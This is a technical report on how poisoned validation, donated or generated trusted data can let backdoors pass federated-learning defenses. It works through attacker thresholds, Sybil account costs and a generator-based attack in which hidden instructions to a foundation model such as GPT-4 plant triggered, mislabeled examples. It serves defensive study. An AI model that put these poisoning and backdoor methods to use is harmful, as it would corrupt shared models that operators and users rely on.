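Clean data may still reveal a backdoor if the server looks at more than accuracy. In *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)* (Lavond, Cheng and Li, 2024), the server trains its own copy of the model on clean trusted data. It then runs that data through all the models and measures, for each class, how far training has shifted each model's output scores. The server excludes any client whose largest shift exceeds a small multiple of the largest shift in the server's copy. This prevented backdoors even when 40 percent of the updates were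 malicious.

FLTrust failed against the same attacks, though it sometimes delayed them. Lavond and colleagues attribute the failure to backdoored clients training mostly on the ordinary task, which makes their gradients look much like honest ones. Cao and colleagues got much better results against backdoors, but they tested an older attack in which malicious clients scale up their updates. The newer tests included attacks that divide the trigger among several clients or change parameters that honest clients seldom alter, and the same malicious clients took part in every round.

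If this defense's trusted examples included triggered ones with the attacker's label, the server's own copy of the model would also learn the backdoor. Its outputs for the attacker's chosen class would shift further, which would raise the cutoff and let more backdoored clients through.

### Validation data that rewards the backdoor

When examples with the backdoor trigger and the attacker's label enter the validation dataset, the server counts the backdoored predictions on them as correct. The following example is original to this report.

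Suppose a validation dataset has 100 examples, five of which contain the backdoor trigger. An honest update produces a model that gets 92 percent of the 95 clean examples right. The model ignores the trigger, so the server marks its answers to all five triggered examples wrong. A backdoored update produces a model that gets only 91 percent of the clean examples right but all five triggered ones, so it scores higher overall.

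| Update | Clean examples right | Triggered examples marked right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 87.4 | 0 | 87.4 |
| Backdoored | 86.45 | 5 | 91.45 |

The backdoored update is worse at the real task and wins by about four points.

For the general case, let a be the honest update's accuracy on clean examples, d the amount by which the backdoored update falls short of it, and p the corruption share. The honest update scores (1 − p)a, and the backdoored one scores (1 − p)(a − d) + p. The backdoored update wins when p > (1 − p)d, which rearranges to

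p > d / (1 + d).

For a one-point gap, the threshold is just under 1 percent, so one triggered example in 100 is barely enough (the backdoored model scores 91.09 and the clean model 91.08). For a five-point gap, it is 4.8 percent. An attacker therefore needs less poison if they train the backdoored model to do well on ordinary inputs. If the backdoor works on only a fraction s of triggered examples, the threshold becomes d / (s + d), where d is the gap. For a one-point gap and a backdoor that works half the time, that is about 2 percent.

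Loss-based scoring is even more sensitive, because one confidently wrong answer can produce a very large loss. Suppose the honest and backdoored models have losses of 0.30 and 0.32 on clean examples, and 6.9 and 0.05 on triggered ones. The backdoored model has the lower total loss once the corruption share passes about 0.3 percent, or 12 examples in a dataset of 4,000. Counting errors instead limits how much any one poisoned example can contribute, though Fang and colleagues had good reason to prefer loss over error rate when the data is clean.

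The attacker's gain from a better score depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose three of ten clients are backdoored and the server drops the three updates with the lowest scores. Ideally, it would keep only honest updates. If five of 100 validation examples contain the trigger, it instead drops three honest updates, and the malicious clients make up three of the remaining seven, or 43 percent of the average. Under loss clustering, the losses just given come to about 0.63 for each honest model and 0.31 for each backdoored one. The low-loss group then contains only the three malicious clients, and their average becomes the new model.

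Zeno's size penalty gives little protection here. It lowers the score of a backdoored update that has been scaled up, but malicious clients that already make up 43 percent of the average have much less need to scale their updates.

The attacker's advantage shrinks once the shared model has learned the backdoor, because honest clients then start each round from a backdoored model and their updates may also classify most of the triggered examples as the attacker intends. The ranking then depends on clean accuracy again until honest training weakens the backdoor and the backdoored updates once more rank higher. The validation data can thus sustain a backdoor that honest training would otherwise erase.

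### Comparison with direction-based scoring

Loss-based and direction-based scores are close relatives. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, use an approximate form of Zeno's score:

score ≈ −⟨Δ, ∇f₀⟩ − ρ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the client's update and ∇f₀ is the gradient of the loss on the server's data. The term in angle brackets is the dot product, which cosine similarity also uses. So for small updates, both kinds of score depend on the same gradient, and if flipped labels reverse that gradient, they reverse both scores. In the one-parameter model of the previous section, this happens when the corruption share exceeds 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to the right class.

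Loss-based and cosine scores differ when updates are large. For that model at q = 0.95, with ten of 100 labels flipped, the validation loss is 0.346. An honest update that raises q to 0.97 increases the loss to 0.378. A malicious update that lowers q to 0.90 reduces the loss to 0.325 and ranks first. A malicious update that lowers q further, to 0.70, increases the loss to 0.441 and ranks last. A cosine score would be 1 for both malicious updates.

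Accuracy-based scoring is much more robust to flipped labels. With two classes, if a fraction p of the validation labels is flipped, a model with true accuracy a scores (1 − p)a + p(1 − a). This score increases with a as long as p is below one half, so the more accurate model still ranks higher.

Backdoor examples in the server's trusted dataset can make the server rank a malicious update above an honest one. Suppose a malicious client adds triggers to a fifth of its training data, and the average gradient of the triggered examples is perpendicular to that of the clean ones. The malicious update matches the server's better than an honest update does once the direction of the server's update is more than halfway from the honest direction to the malicious one. If the two average gradients are equally large, this happens when about 11 percent of the server's data is corrupted. If the triggered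 gradient is ten times as large, because the model already handles clean examples well, about 6 percent is enough.

The table lists these thresholds, which are this report's calculations, not measurements. The first row uses the two-class model at q = 0.95, and the second uses the backdoor examples above.

| Poison in the trusted dataset | Accuracy score | Loss score | Direction score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
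| Flipped labels | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Triggered examples | 1% | 0.3% | 6–11% |

Validation scoring therefore seems to fail with less corrupted data than direction-based scoring when the attack is a backdoor. With flipped labels, which method fails first depends on whether the server counts errors or measures loss. The thresholds would vary with the model and the attack. For direction-based scoring, the threshold for triggered examples also falls as the model improves. If each triggered example affected the server's update a hundred times as much as a clean one, the threshold would be about 1 percent. Even so, crossing that threshold only gives a malicious client somewhat more weight than an honest one, whereas ranking or clustering may exclude honest clients.

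### Redrawing the validation sample

Zeno's server draws new validation examples in every round, only after the updates have arrived, so a malicious client can't tailor its update to those examples. Xie and colleagues used four examples per round and found that even one worked.

Secrecy matters for any defense that relies on a small clean sample. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) illustrates this with a server that estimates an average from many reported values and a few clean ones. An attacker who knows that the clean values average 4.8 can replace half of the honest reports with their reflections across 4.8, turning each 5.0 into 4.6. The two groups are then equally far from 4.8, so the server can't identify the honest one and does no better than with the clean values alone.

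Redrawing helps much less against an attacker who planted some of the examples. The backdoored update does well on any triggered example, so the attacker doesn't need to know which ones the server will draw. If the server draws four examples from 100 and five are triggered, about 19 percent of rounds include at least one, and in most of those the backdoored update easily outscores the honest ones. In the other rounds, four clean examples can hardly reveal a one-point difference in accuracy, so the order of honest and backdoored updates is close to random.

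Small samples can help an attacker with very little poison. One triggered example in 200 is below the 1 percent threshold, so a server that used the full dataset would always rank the honest update first. A server that drew four examples per round would include the triggered one in 2 percent of rounds, and in those rounds it would make up 25 percent of the sample. Drawing new examples would remove the problem only if they came from a cleaner source.

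### Tests with flawed validation data

No published experiment seems to have deliberately poisoned the validation data of a federated defense. The closest experiments use unrepresentative or poor-quality validation data.

Mai and colleagues gave the server 900 images that differed from the clients' data. For handwritten characters, the images were letters and digits generated in a cursive font, with each letter in only one case even where the clients' data had both. For CIFAR-10, they came from another photo collection that has no frogs, which are one of CIFAR-10's classes. Malicious clients flipped labels or reversed their updates. The full defense greatly improved accuracy, in some cases even when more than half the clients were malicious. However, it combines filtering with a robust average, limits on update size and further training on the server's data, so the result doesn't show how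 well the scores worked on their own. Triggered examples in the server's data could also plant a backdoor directly through that further training.

*VARS-FL* (2026) describes a method that uses validation loss to choose which clients take part in training. Switching the validation dataset from the natural mix of classes to equal numbers from each class had little effect over 100 rounds with 100 clients. The researchers attribute this to scoring clients by their improvement in loss rather than by the loss itself. But if all clients start a round from the same model, each client's improvement is the same starting loss minus that client's loss, so both measures rank the clients in the same order. A simpler explanation is that both datasets covered every class with correct labels.

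*FLShield* (2023) has clients validate updates because a server often can't collect clean data that represents all clients. But the ranking then depends on the clients' data, and corruption there can misrank updates too.

The missing experiment would measure how many triggered images in the server's trusted dataset it takes to move the honest clients into the high-loss group. It would be easy to run, because Kritharakis and colleagues have released the code for their clustering defense, which scores digit models on about 4,000 images. The test would replace 12, 40 and 200 of those images with triggered ones and have some clients submit backdoored models.

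## False accounts among volunteers who donate data

The calculations so far took the corruption share as given, but the share an attacker can reach depends on where the server gets its examples. A server with no data may ask its users to donate a few photos or typed sentences each. This brings back the problem the trusted dataset was meant to solve, because the clients being judged now supply the data used to judge them.

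An attacker can exploit data donation by volunteers with Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one attacker presents as separate people or devices. Some can donate poisoned examples while others send updates that agree with those examples. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) says that setting up Sybils may take little more than registering several clients. It also points to example code in which two Sybils badly corrupt a federated model.

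### Who volunteers

Attackers can make up a much larger share of data donors than of all accounts, because they have a reason to volunteer and most people don't. In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) expect clients to be reluctant to give data to the server.

The following calculation is original to this report, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1 percent of them malicious. It asks every user for one example. All the malicious accounts agree, along with 2 percent of the honest users. The attackers' share of the donors is then

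0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0198) ≈ 34%.

If the server builds a root dataset from 100 randomly chosen donors, about 34 of its examples will be poisoned. Poisoning a few percent can be enough to reverse trust scores late in training.

The server might instead invite 5,000 accounts at random. About 50 of them would be malicious and all 50 would accept, but only 99 of the 4,950 honest users would. Attackers would still make up 34 percent of the volunteers, because random selection doesn't change how often each group accepts.

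The table compares these two policies with some others.

| Policy | Malicious donors | Honest donors | Attackers' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open call, 2% of honest users agree | 10,000 | 19,800 | 34% |
| 5,000 random invitations, 2% agree | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Open call, 10% agree | 10,000 | 99,000 | 9% |
| Open call, 20% agree | 10,000 | 198,000 | 5% |
| Open call, all agree | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
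| Open call, 2% agree, attacker can afford a tenth as many accounts | 1,000 | 19,800 | 5% |

Getting more honest users to donate helps a lot, but it can't reduce the attackers' share of donors below their share of accounts. Recruiting honest users is easier with random invitations, which cap the number of malicious donors at about 50. If a server offered each invited user $10 and half of the honest ones agreed, attackers would be 2 percent of the donors and the payments would total about $25,000. The same offer in an open call would give attackers a reason to register more accounts.

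Limiting the number of examples per account prevents a different problem, in which each malicious account donates more data than an honest one. If malicious accounts in the open call gave 50 examples each and honest users gave five, the attacker would supply 83 percent of the data. A limit of five reduces this share to 34 percent. The limit can't reduce it further because it only equalizes accounts, and the attacker has many of them.

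### The price of an account

In the last row of the table, the attacker has a fixed budget and accounts cost ten times as much. Accounts are cheap at present. Many platforms check new accounts by sending a code to a phone number, and The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) reports that getting past this check costs an average of 8 cents on Facebook, 10 cents on Instagram and 12 cents on Amazon. At 10 cents each, getting the 10,000 malicious accounts in the example past the phone check would cost $1,000. An attacker may also need devices that can run the training software, or some way to imitate them.

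The cost of an attack depends on the number of honest donors, not on the size of the service. With 19,800 honest donors, an attacker needs about 1,040 accounts to supply 5 percent of the examples, which costs roughly $100 in phone verification. With only 200 honest donors, the attacker needs 11 accounts, which cost about a dollar.

University of Cambridge researchers, who collected these prices over a year, report that fake accounts for use in the United States and Britain cost almost as little as in Russia. Prices are high in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Identity rules therefore seem to raise the attacker's costs, but they can also discourage honest donors. If a photo ID requirement made accounts ten times as expensive but also halved the number of honest donors, the attackers' share would be 9 percent, compared with 5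 percent if no honest donors were lost.

### DiverseFL: judging each client by its own sample

In an ordinary root dataset, every donated example affects every client's score. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using each client's donation to judge only that client.

In their method, DiverseFL, each client sends the server 1 to 3 percent of its data once, before training starts. The sample has the same mix of labels as the client's full dataset. It goes into an enclave, a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated even from the machine's administrator. In every round, the enclave trains the current model on each client's sample to get a "guiding update" for that client. It accepts the client's real update, z, if z passes two tests against the guiding update, g:

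z · g > 0 and 0.5 < ‖z‖ / ‖g‖ < 2.

The first test checks that the two updates point in broadly the same direction, and the second checks that their lengths are similar. The server then takes a plain average of the accepted updates.

This suits clients with very different data, since a hospital with unusual patients only has to match its own sample. Prakash and colleagues tested it with 23 clients whose data barely overlapped. When five of them trained on flipped labels, the honest clients they plotted passed the direction test in all 1,000 rounds, and the faulty ones passed in at most three. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, 17 of the 23 clients sent random noise. DiverseFL reached 28.5 percent accuracy, the same as a server that knew which clients to exclude. (The figure is low probably because the six remaining clients had examples of only a few of the ten classes.)

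However, Prakash and colleagues assume that clients are "honest-but-faulty", meaning that they follow the rules and donate clean samples but suffer hardware or software errors during training. Their example is a group of accredited hospitals bound by signed agreements. A malicious client could flip the labels in its donated sample and train on data with the same flipped labels. Its update would then match its guiding update and pass both tests.

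The poisoned sample wouldn't change how the server evaluates other clients, but the malicious client's accepted update would still enter the average, and it could be long. In the one-parameter model from the section on trust scores, at q = 0.95, a clean example pulls the parameter up by 0.05 and a flipped one pushes it down by 0.95. A flipped sample therefore produces a guiding update 19 times as long as an honest client's update, and the length test allows the malicious client's real update to be nearly twice as long as that guiding update. One malicious client among 23 could push the parameter down by almost 1.9, more than the 1.1 by which the 22 honest clients together pull it up.

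The damage is limited because honest updates grow as the model gets worse. With one malicious client, q would settle at about 0.92. If more than a third of the clients were malicious, q would fall below one half and the model would start giving wrong answers. Rescaling all accepted updates to the same length, as FLTrust does, would raise that limit from a third to half of the clients. These figures are this report's calculations, and Prakash and colleagues did not test clients that poison their samples.

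### CrowdGuard: letting clients vote

CrowdGuard, a defense proposed by Rieger and colleagues, leaves the data with the clients and sends them the models. In each round, an enclave on each client's machine receives all the models that clients trained, runs them on that client's data, and measures how much each layer's outputs differ from the shared model's. Planting a backdoor usually changes some of a model's inner layers, even if its answers to ordinary inputs stay the same. The enclave looks for statistical outliers among the models and votes on whether each model is benign.

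Because malicious clients can vote dishonestly, the server sorts the clients' voting records into two clusters and discards the smaller one. It then adopts the most common record in the larger cluster.

In the main test, nine of 20 clients sent backdoored models trained to evade detection. Without a defense, the backdoor worked 80 percent of the time. CrowdGuard flagged every malicious model and no honest ones, and it did equally well with 49 malicious clients out of 100. It failed only in the first round of training from a randomly initialized model, when it accepted every update, but the backdoor still didn't work.

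Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can feed its enclave manipulated data and so control its vote. They write that the enclave guarantees "the models' confidentiality but not the votes' integrity." Poisoned validation data can therefore affect the judgment of every client, unlike a poisoned sample in DiverseFL. The poisoned data has little effect while most voters are honest. If most are malicious, the server discards the honest votes and the attacker decides which models the server accepts.

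The method is therefore risky if the voters are volunteers. Not every device has an enclave, and Rieger and colleagues suggest that a server could let a subset of clients vote. They warn that this subset may not have an honest majority. If the server drew 20 voters at random from the donors in the open call, 34 percent of whom are malicious, attackers would have a majority in about 4 percent of draws, by this report's calculation. With a new draw each round, this would happen about 40 times in 1,000 rounds, and an attacker may need only one round to plant a backdoor. If 1 percent of honest users volunteered instead of 2 percent, attackers would make up just over half of all volunteers.

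### CELEST: asking for data when something goes wrong

In *CELEST* (Ongun, Boboila and colleagues, 2022), organizations train a shared model to recognize malicious web traffic. Each organization keeps a small "trust dataset" and tests every new version of the shared model on it. If the loss rises too far above its previous minimum, the organization reports the problem and sends the dataset to the server.

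The server first checks the examples of malicious traffic with outside tools such as VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and web addresses. It also confirms that an earlier version of the model did well on the dataset and that the current version does much worse. Then it rebuilds the previous round's model, leaving out a different client each time. If a client's update raised the loss by more than a threshold, the server removes that client from training and reverses its contribution.

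Ongun and colleagues tested this with 30 clients. Five were malicious and tried to hide one kind of attack traffic, and five others had correctly labeled examples of it. The researchers measured detection with a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.93 to 0.11 without the defense and recovered to 0.93 with it. Two other attacks reduced it to 0.08 and 0.06, and the defense restored it to 0.89 and 0.65, close to the scores with no attack.

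A false report could do serious harm, because one client's dataset can get another client expelled. An attacker might submit traffic from a new kind of malware, labeled as harmless. If VirusTotal doesn't recognize the malware yet, the label looks correct. An older version of the model would also have treated the traffic as harmless, so the dataset would pass the second check once the model learned to flag that traffic. The server would then trace the increase in loss to updates from clients that had learned to detect the malware, and remove those clients. Ongun and colleagues tested malicious updates but not false reports.

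This attack is hard to carry out because the clients are known organizations, the attacker needs malware that the tools miss, and the server's operators discuss each case with the client they suspect. A service that collects photos or typed text would have much weaker protection because tools for checking examples may not exist in fields such as image classification, as Ongun and colleagues point out. The server would have to inspect the donated examples itself.

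### What attestation proves

DiverseFL and CrowdGuard both rely on remote attestation, in which the processor measures the code in an enclave and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. A remote party can check the signature to confirm that a genuine enclave is running the expected program. In DiverseFL, this assures clients that the server will use their samples only to compute guiding updates. In CrowdGuard, it stops clients from copying each other's models.

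Neither use shows that the data is true. A phone's owner can photograph a stop sign, label it as a speed limit sign and give it to the enclave. The attestation would be valid, because the right program ran on the data it received.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a more thorough version of attestation that has the same limit. Secure hardware on the client's device logs the order in which the training program executes its steps and monitors important values for changes. The loaded dataset is read-only. The device signs the log together with a one-time number from the server, so an attacker can't reuse an old log.

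In tests, the attackers either redirected the program to a malicious training procedure or replaced its update. Sentinel reduced the success rate of backdoors to zero in every setting, while with FLTrust it was as high as 49.5 percent. Training took 9 to 20 percent longer on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. But these attacks tampered with training after it had started. Sentinel can detect changes made to the dataset after it is loaded, though a dataset that was false from the start produces a normal log. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also say that the system doesn't directly defend against physical attacks, including attacks on a device's sensors.

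Attestation could still make Sybil accounts more expensive. If the server accepted one donation per physical chip, an attacker would need a real device for each account, not just a 10-cent phone check. This would reduce volunteers' privacy, because the server, or whoever checks the chips, would have to recognize devices that had already donated.

### Telling real accounts from false ones

The alternatives are to look for suspicious behavior or to verify identities. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) compared the two in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. They split real hospital records among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict in-hospital deaths, and added two to 15 Sybils. The score in the table is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than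 guessing.

| Defense | 5 identical Sybils | 10 identical Sybils | 5 varied Sybils |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of all updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | no collapse |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Identity check | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The median failed once half of the participants were Sybils. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose past updates are too similar, so it gave identical Sybils no weight, even when they made up 60 percent of participants. But when each Sybil added its own random noise, the Sybils' updates were less similar than those of the honest hospitals, and FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. Five of these varied Sybils had all the weight within 16 rounds of joining.

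These tests compared model updates, but searching donated examples for near-copies would probably have the same weakness, because an attacker who writes the examples can make them as varied as real ones.

For the identity check, a licensing board or health ministry issues each hospital a digital credential, and the system rejects any update from a sender without one. It rejected every Sybil, regardless of what it sent. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the design, provided the issuer is honest and keeps its signing key safe.

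The identity check did not stop malicious hospitals with valid credentials. When the two largest hospitals flipped their labels, the average score fell to 0.41. Adding the median after the check brought it back to 0.89, since the two malicious hospitals were a minority of the ten. Tertulino and colleagues say the check tolerates a malicious majority, as FLTrust does, without needing any data on the server. This is true only if the majority consists of false accounts, a restriction that FLTrust with clean root data does not have.

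A small network whose members donate the trusted data is exposed even if its identity checks are perfect. If three to six hospitals contribute equally, one malicious hospital supplies between 17 and 33 percent of the examples. Reaching the top of that range took 10,000 false accounts in the open call.

In the hospital system, a shared ledger permanently records which participant submitted each update, which helps with later investigations and reveals little about patients. A similar ledger would be much more intrusive for people who donate their own photos or messages, because it could link a named person to private material. One possible remedy is a cryptographic proof that shows a donor holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Tertulino and colleagues released code for such proofs but did not evaluate it.

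According to the survey of federated learning security, some systems limit how many new clients can join in each round instead of checking identities. This slows an attacker who registers thousands of accounts at once but does much less against one who registers them gradually and waits. Tertulino and colleagues raise the same objection to schemes that give more trust to accounts with a good record.

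### Collecting from employees

A company can avoid false accounts by collecting examples from its own staff, as Cao and colleagues suggest. It already knows who they are and pays them, so nearly all of them can take part. If everyone asked contributes equally, the attackers' share of the examples equals their share of the group.

The main risk is then an insider. If ten employees each produce ten examples, one disloyal employee controls 10 percent of the dataset. If 100 employees each produce one example, the share falls to 1 percent, which is still about enough for a good backdoor to succeed under accuracy-based scoring. An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets the same influence. Whoever merges the contributions can change all of them, so spreading the work over more people helps only if someone else compares the finished dataset with what each person submitted.

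Employees may also differ from the people who use the product. They often live in the same few cities and speak the same languages, which could make the root data lopsided. Mouri and colleagues found in tests that lopsided root data is a weakness of FLTrust. Volunteers may be unrepresentative too, but a company can choose which employees to ask.

Cao and colleagues also suggest hiring people to label examples. If the company knows the workers, this is much like using employees. If it recruits them through an online marketplace, one person may again be running many accounts, and the company would then be paying for the poisoned examples.

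## Poisoned public datasets and data generators

Instead of collecting examples from people, a server can download a public dataset or generate one. This removes the problem of false donors, but the server then depends on whoever controls the dataset or the generator. If the server trains a model on poisoned data, the data can plant a backdoor even when every client is honest, but if the server only uses the data to score client updates, a backdoor still has to come from a client.

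### Why servers use proxy data

Many servers need shared data for reasons unrelated to defense. In distillation-based federated learning, clients share predictions instead of model updates, or in addition to them. In the basic version, each client runs its model on the same proxy dataset and sends its predictions to the server, which averages them and trains a model to reproduce the averages. This lets clients use different kinds of model, and they often have less to send. With 10,000 proxy images and ten classes, a client sends 100,000 numbers per round, compared with about 11 million for an update to ResNet-18, a common image classifier.

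Suitable public data may not exist for tasks such as diagnosing rare diseases or detecting faults in industrial machines. Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, reviewed 51 studies of these systems and found that 39 used generated, synthetic or hybrid data, while only ten used public datasets alone.

Only three of the 51 studies considered poisoning or backdoors, and none measured how often an attack succeeded with and without a defense. Freire and colleagues call for standard tests, including tests of backdoors that enter through the proxy data or a generator on the server. They also found that no study had released its full synthetic dataset, which they criticize because it makes results hard to reproduce. It also prevents outsiders from checking the data for poisoning.

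### Scoring and training

Proxy data used only for scoring can change only how the server weights and scales the clients' updates, as root data does in standard FLTrust. When the server trains on proxy data, the examples change the model directly. This happens when the server pretrains the initial model on them, in every round in which it trains on the clients' averaged predictions, and in defenses such as BR-DRAG that mix the server's own update into the result.

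### How a compromised generator plants a backdoor

Three papers from overlapping teams test the training route. In each, the server generates its dataset with foundation models, large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the dataset only for pretraining. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) uses it for pretraining and also has clients with different models exchange predictions on it. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) uses it to pretrain models and to combine them on the server, and also tests existing defenses.

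The attacker controls hidden instructions that the language model receives along with the server's requests, and does not tamper with any client or the server's training code. In the 2023 papers, the server obtains an open-source model that already contains such instructions. In the 2024 paper, the attacker can access the requests that the server sends to a commercial model.

Someone with that access could often alter the finished dataset instead, so the results should apply to poisoned synthetic data however it was poisoned. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a study of malicious servers that plant backdoors in federated language models, similarly notes that such a server may have simpler options than the paper's own attack, such as editing the model directly or tampering with its data.

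The attack has four steps.

1. The server asks the foundation model for labeled examples. Most are normal, but some contain a trigger and have the attacker's label.
2. The server trains an initial model on these examples, or has each client do so. The model learns the backdoor along with the ordinary task.
3. The clients fine-tune the model on their own clean data, which weakens the backdoor.
4. In the two later papers, training continues on the client models' predictions for the same synthetic examples. Some of these contain the trigger, so the models also pass on the backdoor.

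Each experiment used 10,000 synthetic examples per task, with text from GPT-4 and images from Dall-E. Training lasted 50 rounds. The text triggers were an odd word or an irrelevant sentence, and the image triggers were a small white square or, in the first paper, a tennis ball in a picture of a dog. The poisoning rate in the main tests was 20 percent. In the two later papers, this means that 20 percent of the examples in each class other than the attacker's target contained the trigger. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 18 percent of all examples were therefore corrupted.

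The table shows selected results, in percent. The last column gives the success rate of an ordinary backdoor attack by a malicious client. "Even" and "uneven" describe how the researchers spread the classes among the clients.

| Use of the synthetic set | Task and clients | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, poisoned set | Backdoor success, poisoned set | Backdoor success, malicious client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
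| Pretraining only | Movie reviews, 100, even | 89.9 | 89.3 | 99.8 | 65.8 |
| Pretraining only | News topics, 100, even | 91.7 | 91.7 | 93.8 | 7.5 |
| Pretraining only | CIFAR-10, 100, even | 69.0 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 6.0 |
| Pretraining and exchange between clients | CIFAR-10, 50, uneven | 48.2 | 43.0 | 83.8 | 7.4 |
| Pretraining and exchange between clients | News topics, 5, uneven | 90.7 | 91.7 | 19.8 | 41.9 |
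| Pretraining and combining on the server | CIFAR-10, 100, even | 66.3 | 63.9 | 96.4 | 4.0 |
| Pretraining and combining on the server | CIFAR-10, 10, even | 81.6 | 81.7 | 93.8 | 40.6 |

The poisoned set had its largest advantage over the malicious client when there were many clients. In the tests with 100 clients, the server picked only 10 or 15 for each round, so a single malicious client seldom took part, while the poisoned initial model reached every client. With five or ten clients, all of whom took part in every round, the malicious client was much more effective and sometimes outperformed the poisoned set.

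Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed in most of the text tests. On CIFAR-10 it fell by up to 5 points, which makes the attack less stealthy than the papers suggest, but an operator would notice the drop only by comparing the model with one trained on a clean set. The success rates for movie reviews should be compared with the results without an attack, when the models still gave the attacker's label to between 11 and 42 percent of triggered reviews.

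In CIFAR-10 tests with five clients that exchanged predictions, Li and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 5 percent, a corruption share of 4.5 percent, and the backdoor still worked about 75 percent of the time.

### What keeps the backdoor alive

In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues tested the two uses of the synthetic set separately and together, with ten clients and CIFAR-10. When they poisoned only the data for pretraining, the backdoor worked well at first, but clean fine-tuning reduced its success rate to about 10 percent by the end. When they poisoned only the data for combining models, the backdoor took 40 rounds to reach a success rate of 80 percent. When they poisoned both, the rate stayed above 80 percent throughout.

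In the second of these tests, the backdoor could only have come from the false labels, because all the clients' data was clean and no client's model had the backdoor at the start. When the server combines models, it trains on each synthetic example's label, with a weight of 20 percent, and on the clients' average prediction for that example, with a weight of 80 percent.

As a simplified example, suppose that after fine-tuning, the clients' models assign the attacker's label an average probability of 0.5 on triggered examples. The combined target is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the server's training strengthens the backdoor again. Without the false label, the target would be 0.5, and the next round of fine-tuning would lower it further.

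When Li and colleagues raised the weight on the labels above 60 percent, the backdoor's success rate fell from 85 to 65 percent, even though the calculation implies that a larger weight should strengthen the backdoor. They don't explain the drop.

In the 2023 system with different client models, the labels affect only the initial training. Afterwards the clients learn from their average prediction alone. Each exchange preserves the backdoor, because a client that is losing it can relearn it from the others. Li and colleagues say that each exchange reinforces the backdoor, but nothing raises the average. This may partly explain the erratic results with five clients and unevenly spread news topics, where the backdoor succeeded 20 percent of the time with different models and 76 percent when all the clients used the same one.

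How long a backdoor lasts without reinforcement probably depends on how much clean training follows. In the first paper, a backdoor from pretraining alone still had a 74 percent success rate on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds, but only 15 of the 100 clients trained in each round. In the 2024 test where the backdoor faded, all ten clients trained in every round, so each round used nearly seven times as many clean images. The two tests also used different triggers and target classes.

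Newer attacks are designed to survive fine-tuning or even exploit it. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numerical features, with a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the whole model. If a server started federated training from such an encoder, honest clients' training could activate the backdoor, and tests of the initial model might not detect it.

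A backdoor could also persist in layers that the clients never train. In *Federated Art Chase*, the clients update only the last layer, which holds 1.3 percent of the model's parameters. Their updates could train that layer to ignore the signal from a backdoor in the earlier layers, but they couldn't remove the backdoor.

### Why filters for unusual clients miss it

A client's update is the model it returns minus the model it received. If the received model already contains the backdoor, the subtraction cancels it out, and the update shows only what the client learned from its clean data. Comparing clients doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because they all carry the same planted behavior. Even a perfect filter would accept every update and leave the backdoor in place.

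Li and colleagues tested seven defenses against their 2024 attack, and the table gives the results for two of the image tasks. Each cell shows the backdoor's success rate in percent, followed in parentheses by the drop in accuracy caused by the defense, in percentage points.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, 10 clients, even | CIFAR-100, 5 clients, uneven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 | 83 |
| Shortening long updates | 72 (3) | 46 (4) |
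| Shortening updates and adding noise | 80 (15) | 44 (4) |
| Krum | 93 (2) | 79 (13) |
| Three other aggregation defenses | 93 (under 1) | 80–82 (under 1) |
| Pruning after training | 85 (1) | 65 (2) |

Krum and the three other aggregation defenses made almost no difference, as expected from the argument above. Limiting the length of updates helped somewhat, though it's not clear why, since the clients' updates were honest. Pruning uses the clients' clean data to find and remove neurons that may carry the backdoor. It works on the model itself, after the poisoned data no longer has any influence. In one test on news topics, pruning cut the backdoor's success rate from 76 to 38 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, but in other tests it helped much less.

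The two earlier papers say their attacks can evade existing defenses, but neither tested any. The 2024 paper did not test any defense that uses a trusted dataset. No later study seems to have run the missing tests. The generators in all three papers are several generations old.

### False predictions on a clean public dataset

There is good evidence that distillation resists malicious clients when the public data is clean. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) studies a setting where clients send the server only their predictions on an unlabeled public dataset, and malicious clients can send false predictions.

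Their influence is limited because a prediction is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Two such lists can be at most √2 apart, the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Roux and colleagues prove that if a share m of the clients is malicious, the error they cause in the server's gradient is at most

√2 · C · m,

where C depends on the model and the public data. Ordinary model updates have no such limit, which is how one client could send −59 in the ten-client example and control the average.

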